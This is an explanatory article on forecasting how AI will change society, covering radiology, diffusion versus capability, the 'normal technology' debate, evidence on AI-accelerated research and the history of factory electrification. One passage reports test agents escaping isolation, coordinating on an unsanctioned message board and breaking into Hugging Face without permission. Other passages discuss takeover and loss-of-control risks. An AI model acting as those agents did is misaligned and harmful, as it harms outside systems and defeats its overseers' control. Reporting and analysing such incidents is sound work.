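# Forecasting how AI will change society through gradual social and technical change

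## What is being forecast, and the terms used

Forecasting the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how, how much and by when AI will change work, production, government and daily life. The subject draws on computer science, economics, the history of technology and research on forecasting. Some forecasters expect the large effects to follow once AI reaches a particular level of ability. Others expect machines, institutions and people's goals to change one another over a long period, and they look to earlier technologies such as electricity to see how this might happen.

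When AI will be able to do a task is a different question from when society will change, and the two answers can be far apart. Radiology, the branch of medicine that reads X-rays and other scans, is an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "godfather of AI", told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to do their tasks better than humans within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A year later, a free model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. It could classify a scan in under a second on a single consumer graphics card. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Deena Mousa's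 *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

Meanwhile, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade, their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers cannot fill their vacancies. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and he was largely right about that. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits him with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds physicians' performance. The headcount does not isolate the effect of AI, since an ageing population and wider insurance coverage also raised demand for scans, and it does not show what will happen in the next decade. Still, the accuracy of the software in 2017 was not enough to predict the number of radiologists in 2026.

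### The software and the system around it

A *socio-technical system* lies between the two. It consists of a technology and the people, organisations, rules and habits that make it work. For software that reads scans, the system includes the scanners and their operators, the doctors who order scans and act on the reports, the regulator, the hospital's records department and several kinds of insurer. Any of these can limit how the software is used. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final read. Malpractice policies often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. The share must be higher for radiologists who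 read scans remotely all day. According to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, a shortage that a better image-reading model does not reduce. The system also includes medical training. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) points out that doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

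*Capability* means what an AI system can do when someone tests or tries it, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Capability can vary with the setting. The accuracy of a radiology model can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals that did not supply its training data, so a model that can do a task on a benchmark (a standardised test) may not be able to do it in a clinic.

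Four further terms mark the way from a new method to a changed way of working. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate them in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and the scan reader illustrates each:

- *Invention* is the development of new AI methods. Here it was the neural network that learns to recognise patterns in images from labelled examples.
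- *Innovation* is the development of products and applications. A company builds the network into a tool that moves urgent cases to the top of a radiologist's list and writes a draft report into the hospital's records.
- *Adoption* is the decision by a person or organisation to use the technology. A hospital buys the tool, or a radiologist switches it on.
- *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology through a population and into the way people do their work. Hospitals across the country have the tool, and they have rearranged rotas, training and responsibility for errors around it.

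Adoption can be much more common than success. One 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists made any use of AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Wide use also doesn't prove that a technology is beneficial. The FDA approved an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms in 1998, Medicare began to pay extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 about 74% of US mammograms were processed with it. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics found that the seven clinics using such software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

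A *general-purpose technology* is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) takes its definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, who add that such a technology starts out with "much scope for improvement". Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples. A scan reader has one use in one sector, so it does not qualify, but the learning methods inside it might, because people also use them for translation, programming and many other tasks. Economists who call AI a general-purpose technology mean these methods.

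### Three stages and their forecasters

A forecast can aim at any point along this route, and much confusion comes from forecasts that do not specify which. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, divide the route into three stages:

- *Capability existence*: the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
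- *Operational deployment*: the point at which widely used products or workflows include the capability, before broad social effects appear.
- *Onset of societal transformation*: the point at which AI begins to have a measurable effect, on a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists and AI researchers usually forecast capability, and economists usually forecast economic transformation. The RAND framework does not link deployment to any profession, and most of the forecasting methods that Sarma and colleagues review are for forecasting capability. They give an example of how people can misunderstand each other when they forecast different things. One researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, by 2030. An economist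 predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right, even though they seem to disagree, because the first forecast is about capability and the second is about economic transformation.

The time between stages varies. US factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster than wiring, though, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment. A capability can also matter before it spreads. For example, one group can do damage with a system that finds flaws in other people's software, even if no one else has heard of the system. Sarma and colleagues therefore argue that safety and security measures should respond to developments in capability, while labour and education policy can wait for signs of economic change.

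### Transformation as a matter of degree

The third stage is *transformation*, a lasting change in how a society produces, governs itself and lives. It comes in degrees, so it needs a scale. People have used "transformative AI" for anything from new banking software to a second industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set a minimum condition, which they call practical irreversibility. A change meets it if even a group with the will, knowledge and resources to try could not undo the change. Electricity meets this condition because removing it now would stop hospitals and trade and kill a catastrophic number of people. *Lock-in* is a related term for a state in which an early choice has become too hard to reverse. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is a harmless example.

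Beyond that condition, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask how broad a change is, meaning how many areas of life it reaches, and how extreme, meaning how large it is for its period. This gives them three levels:

- *Narrowly transformative* AI could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- *Transformative* AI could do so across most important aspects of life, and a general rise in productivity would be a key sign of it. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
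- *Radically transformative* AI could, in addition, shift the measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

The levels describe potential, and AI need not reach them in order. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed war without leading to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow that a sudden technical advance could have radical effects without smaller effects beforehand as a warning. They find no single technology that clearly caused change at the highest level on its own. Such change came from clusters of inventions, perhaps together with other social changes, and AI may be closer to a cluster than to one invention.

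The writer Nate Silver offers a finer scale in his book *On the Edge*. His Technological Richter Scale runs from 1, a passing thought in the shower, to 10. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, reproduces the definitions. The upper levels are the ones that matter for AI:

| Level | Silver's description | Silver's examples | Placing by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone |
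|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) | None given |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity: transformative |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture: radically transformative; nuclear weapons: narrowly transformative |
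| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking the dominant position from humans | None given |

Silver's scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale. Each step up means ten times the impact and a tenth as many inventions, so the few inventions at level 9 would together have mattered as much as all those at level 8. There is no way to check this, because the impact of an invention, unlike the movement of the ground, has no unit of measurement. The ratings are therefore judgements, and people can disagree about them. Mowshowitz, for example, rejects Silver's rating of the blockchain in the 7s and would give it a low 6 at best.

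The two schemes rank nuclear weapons differently. Silver puts them above electricity because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, and he counts that possibility even though it has not happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put them below electricity because their effects stayed within a few domains. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still rate it differently, if one fears a small chance of catastrophe and the other studies daily life. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) collects experts' ratings of AI on Silver's scale, with the rise of humans as the example for level 10.

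### Speed, smoothness and advice

*Gradual* change proceeds through many connected steps without a single decisive event, and the steps can follow one another quickly. Radiology changed this way within a decade. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced X-ray film with digital files. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Doctors then ordered more scans because the results came back sooner, and the use of imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could have effects on the scale of electricity's in much less time, because it runs on information technology already in place. They warn that businesses might then have too little time to find new uses for the workers AI displaces.

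Capability can also improve continuously without society changing continuously. Suppose each hospital starts using scan-reading software once the software's accuracy, *c*, reaches the hospital's own requirement. If *F*(*c*) is the share of hospitals whose requirement is *c* or lower, the share using the software at time *t* is *F*(*c*(*t*)). If requirements vary widely, *F* rises gradually, and steady gains in accuracy bring steady growth in use. If one regulator sets the same requirement for all hospitals, *F* is a step function. Accuracy can then rise for years with no effect on use, until a small gain meets the requirement and every hospital starts using the software at once. In practice, hospitals need time to buy and test the software, so the increase in use is less abrupt.

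European breast screening took a step of this kind in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara obtained the first EU clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Most European programmes have each mammogram read twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% are normal, so the clearance could eventually affect a great deal of work. At least one radiologist still reads any scan that the software does not find clearly normal, according to *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (Pixel Magazine, 2026). In the opposite case, CheXNet, an abrupt test result was followed by years of piecemeal adoption.

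*Forecasting* is easy to confuse with *prescribing*, as Hinton did in his remark. He forecast that AI would soon read images better than doctors, and he advised people to stop training radiologists. His advice also assumed that reading images was most of what hospitals needed radiologists for. Medical schools that followed it would have made today's shortage worse. Even a correct forecast does not settle what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and choose differently because they have different values, options or tolerance for risk. Narayanan and Kapoor keep forecast and prescription separate when they call AI a normal technology. They offer the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it, and a reader could accept one of these and reject another.

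Many of these disagreements reflect an older one about what drives social change. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines social change. *Social construction* is the opposing view that people and institutions decide which designs get built, what they are for and which of them last, so the same device can have different effects in different places. A determinist would regard the payment rules in US radiology as delaying an outcome that the software makes inevitable. A social constructionist would say the rules help make the software an assistant in the US, while a regulator's decision lets it work alone in another country. Neither view is convincing in its pure form. Nuclear weapons changed the calculations of every great power, including those that would have preferred a world without them. AI surveillance could permanently strengthen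 authoritarian governments, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think this depends more on politics than on the technology. A strict determinist can forecast from the curve of AI capability alone, but anyone who thinks institutions affect the outcome also needs evidence about laws, budgets and working habits, which rarely follow a curve.

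## Does a single capability threshold decide when society changes?

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI capability that would have sudden, society-wide effects once a system reached it. An influential version of the idea is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined in 2016 as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify which ability would set off such a change, so anyone using it to forecast a date has to supply one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has listed some candidates in his description of "powerful AI", which can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

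People who hold the threshold view today usually name a narrower ability, doing AI research without human help. They expect it to lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI company has its systems design their successors, the successors do this work better, and each generation takes less time than the last. This would produce *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defends his expectation that this will happen by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that it could happen much sooner. He thinks that if nothing slows development, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a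 year.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, do not think a single capability threshold decides when society changes. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and the bomb changed world politics at once. They argue that AGI would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and regulators no reason to act differently the next day.

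Their case rests on four premises:

- Benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it.
- Deployment needs *complementary investment*, meaning the new skills, processes, equipment and rules without which a technology does not pay off.
- Most limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI system, so greater capability does not remove them.
- Capabilities arrive unevenly, so no test marks the moment when AI becomes general.

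If all four are true, forecasters cannot predict the date of a social change from a curve of AI capability, and people have many chances to influence the outcome along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

### Effects without wide deployment

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. It cites a 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he later conceded that his predictions about its social effects were, on the whole, wrong even about the direction. This is only one forecast, but it is useful because the same person made both kinds of prediction at the same time.

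A research laboratory can bypass most of the chain, though. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a few organisations, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, now run thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. If these agents make AI research much faster, capability can rise quickly even if hospitals and banks adopt nothing. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

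Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI methods could improve at any speed while products and diffusion still moved at human speed. They also expect bottlenecks within research, because computing power is costly, some abilities may require data from interaction with the real world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect the ones that lead to breakthroughs. But they concede that they could be wrong about this and that self-improvement might bring some sudden effects even if wide diffusion took longer, so they want early warning systems for it.

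If deployment includes a company's use of its own system, the premise is almost impossible to refute, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis close to a tautology. This broad definition also makes the premise less reassuring, because the time to adapt comes from slow diffusion through many organisations, and a single laboratory can reorganise itself much faster than an economy can.

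Some harms also need little diffusion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking than earlier models that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. These organisations began looking for flaws in their systems because one model existed, even though almost nobody could use it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

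Mythos Preview is therefore a counterexample to the first premise, at least for security, but it is a poor example of a society-wide threshold. Its effects stayed mostly within one field, and it was seven months ahead of a trend, which does not amount to a break from it. The outcome also depended on a decision about access, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. That decision delayed general access to this class of model only briefly. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

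### Can AI supply its own complements?

After a capability exists, people still have to build useful products, train staff, reorganise work and change laws and norms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. It also argues that slow institutions are not evidence about the technology itself, so AI could spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this because their prediction is about the pace of social effects, so the disagreement is mostly about the word "normal".

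A more serious difficulty is that AI might provide the complements itself. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft the new procedures and train the staff, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory or teach its workers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that general AI methods had never come close to replacing the hand-built parts of a product. Their example was a social media site's recommendation system, where a learning model does the ranking but people still write perhaps a million lines of other code. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, events have already refuted this. Some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code.

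Narayanan replied in a September 2026 note that many companies were already using AI to write nearly all their code and still needed software engineers. He wrote that these companies were releasing software somewhat faster, but it was unclear whether their users were better off, and the companies were running into problems with code quality, long-term maintenance and burnout.

Narayanan and Kapoor appear to have been wrong about who would write the code, but their prediction of how much difference it would make appears to have held up so far. The period is short, and the evidence on users is thin. Software companies are also the easiest case for an AI that supplies its own complements, because most of what they need is more software. A hospital needs some things that software cannot provide, such as a change in who is allowed to sign a report.

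### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its *power*, the ability to modify the environment. Power depends on the access and authority that people give the system. For example, an AI system might know more than any medical researcher, but it could not do the whole job unless society allowed it to run large experiments on people, and a better model would not change that. *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), The Ezra Klein Show's 9 October interview with Narayanan, takes its title from the same distinction. In it, he argues that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a road map.

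*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that intelligence has always come with power over the environment. The world's most powerful people are not its most intelligent, but they employ highly intelligent people such as physicists, and an AI system could hire people and other AI systems in the same way. Capability and power are still distinct, because two things can be correlated without being the same. The forecast depends on whether people can limit the power of AI systems as their capability rises.

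An incident in July 2026 suggests that this is difficult. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in the following month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had not given its agents permission to do any of this. The agents' capability helped them get past an external limit, which would be unlikely if the third premise were true. The premise is more likely to hold for limits that do not depend on computer security, such as the time a clinical trial takes.

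Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI are external to the technology and *should be*, and they expect commercial incentives, with regulation where necessary, to discourage companies from deploying AI without oversight. This is partly a recommendation, so the forecast depends on people following it. The education writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that talk of "normal" technology implies that progress is inevitable, much as talk of superintelligence does, and hides the question of who has power. Following the historian David Noble, she argues that engineers serve the interests of companies and the state. If she is right, a forecaster also has to ask whether the people in charge of the external limits want to keep them.

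### Uneven capabilities and named milestones

Using a threshold requires a test for whether AI has crossed it, and Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in every kind of test for AGI. Definitions based on economic effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, describe the state of the world, so nobody can check them in a laboratory, and they are met only after AI has already diffused. Definitions based on human-like understanding are hard to apply because researchers cannot easily observe what goes on inside a model. Benchmarks are easy to apply, but developers then build systems that do well on them and aren't necessarily useful.

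Mathematics is an example of how uneven AI capability can be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI therefore now routinely proves unsolved theorems, one of the items on Amodei's list.

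The effects outside mathematics have been large in some areas and hard to find in others. In cryptography, a mathematical result can itself be an attack. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a way to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the next day. By contrast, an AI-generated method of multiplying integers, which OpenAI published in October, beat a limit that most experts had thought final, but by so little that engineers have hardly any reason to change their software. Proofs are also unusually easy to put to use within mathematics, because a computer can check them and mathematicians don't need patients, permits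 or factories to use them.

Research judgement has advanced less evenly than proof. Three tests from the second half of 2026 measure it in different ways:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The estimated agreement of human researchers with the benchmark's answers was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 reached 60%, and guessing would give 50%.
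- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write research proposals from the literature of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human communities in their broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

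*IdeaTaste* rewards a model for resembling human researchers, so a better idea that nobody had thought of would score badly. The other two papers also rely on human judgement of quality. Of the three, only Hall and Myers compared choosing a question with designing a study, and they found the models weaker at choosing a question.

This unevenness undermines "AGI" as a milestone but does not rule out more specific thresholds. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term was useful while AI was far from every definition of it. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She proposes that anyone predicting a sudden change should name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as humans,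 which could cause massive and permanent job loss; and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply energy and chips.

Each of her milestones comes with its own mechanism, so the fourth premise does not rule them out. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want to monitor recursive self-improvement, as she does, but note that AGI might arrive long before or long after it. In his September note, Narayanan also wrote that human control could break down with "full" self-improvement, a closed loop without human involvement. He thinks regulating such loops is better than regulating superintelligence or limiting computing power.

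### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how fast the company was improving its models. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and test results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused most of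 the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Outsiders cannot fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) still takes the assessment as a sign that fully automated research may be less than a year away if the trend continues.

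The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had one speed-up from the same technique, at different times, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but found none on a fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

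Another set of data comes from OpenAI, which in November published the *log-perplexity* of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. This number measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens (short pieces of words or code), it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The number fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

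LessWrong user gw thinks ordinary causes could explain the break (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect at once. It is also unclear what the break means, because broader capability indexes do not show it. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

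*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of research skill. It gave 20 models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the result. The study compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. The score is a compute multiplier, so a researcher who gets as far as the expert with half the computing power scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt.

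The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn measured the same models by the quality of their final results, he found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The first trend will matter more to people who think AI research is limited by computing power than to people who think good final results are what matters.

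Even a very large gain on one part of research can have a modest effect on the whole. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled why an enormous increase in the code that a laboratory produces might speed up its research far less. The basic arithmetic is simple. If coding takes a share *s* of researchers' time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes

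1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. With *s* at one half, coding that is ten times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and even instant coding cannot do better than 2. The rest of the work is a *bottleneck task*, one that limits total output because other tasks cannot substitute for it. This argument stops working if AI speeds up the rest as well, and TasteVal suggests that it has begun to do so for the design of experiments. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

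AI progress has probably sped up at one or more leading companies, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. The evidence does not yet show a loop in which each gain produces a larger one.

It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold, even one it defined itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Measurement may also become harder as models improve, a problem named in the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Thresholds may still help companies decide when to stop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree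 on limits based partly on loss, of which log-perplexity is one form, and cross each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. For example, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

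### What would count as being wrong

Karnofsky's definition only names a possible effect, but the claim that automated AI research will produce that effect could prove false. The claim would be doubtful if a company handed all its research over to AI and its next few generations of models improved at about the usual rate, or if AI capability rose sharply and daily life, employment and government changed no faster than before. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If he is right, a test of the claim will come soon.

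In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. If the event his critics fear most happened, then, the framework would stop applying but would not be proved wrong. In September he made a riskier prediction, that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not bring a discontinuity. He expected people to keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He would be wrong if AI took over that work too and employers soon stopped needing people for it.

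In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and the economist Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. If it happens, that will favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of more than 2.5 (0.5 divided by 0.2). If it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by a factor of more than 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5), which is weak evidence. Their expectations for 2027 differ more clearly. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

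## Why large effects came decades after past inventions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy largely because electricity did. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. But output per hour in American factories rose only slowly until about 1920. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals from the period to work out what happened in between.

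### From the steam engine to the single-storey plant

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Belts between floors ran through holes that could let a fire spread. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

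The owners of the first electric factories replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Large amounts of electricity were still expensive or unavailable, so a big factory gained from the change only if it could get cheap current, usually generated by a nearby river. Even then it gained little, because fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs.

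During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors in about 40 workshops, and a workshop could stop its motor when it had no work. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. It also allowed new factory layouts. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main hall, a layout that belts from a central engine could hardly have served. But manufacturers often had to pay for a power station as well as motors. As late as 1909, factories themselves generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity.

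*Unit drive*, with a separate motor on each machine, removed the shafts altogether. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but it did not become the usual method until after the First World War. It needed several other things:

- *Motors.* A shared motor only had to meet the average load of its group, but a separate motor had to meet its machine's peak load. Unit drive could therefore require five to seven times as much motor capacity.
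- *Machine tools.* In 1901 toolmakers still built most of their machines for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range for unit drive, and a textbook of 1928 still described the built-in motor as a trend.
- *Cheap power from utilities.* Steam turbines and long-distance transmission made large power stations economical. By 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that political changes helped utilities escape regulation by individual towns and raise capital for regional networks.
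- *New buildings.* Few owners would scrap a working plant. David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s, when high investment gave many firms the chance to build again.

Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so factories could be light, single-storey buildings. At an engineering meeting in 1901, manufacturers who had adopted electric drive reported that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same machines, workers and floor space. These estimates came from enthusiasts, but they explain why Devine thinks fuel savings mattered so little.

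Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) sets out the figures for the whole sector:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
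| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The share of electric motors rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 points in the 1920s, but output per hour rose by only 12% in the 1910s and by 72% in the 1920s. The rising share of motors therefore cannot explain the timing of the gains. The spread of unit drive and new factory layouts fits the timing better, though Devine had to infer the spread of unit drive from textbooks and technical debates because nobody collected comprehensive figures at the time.

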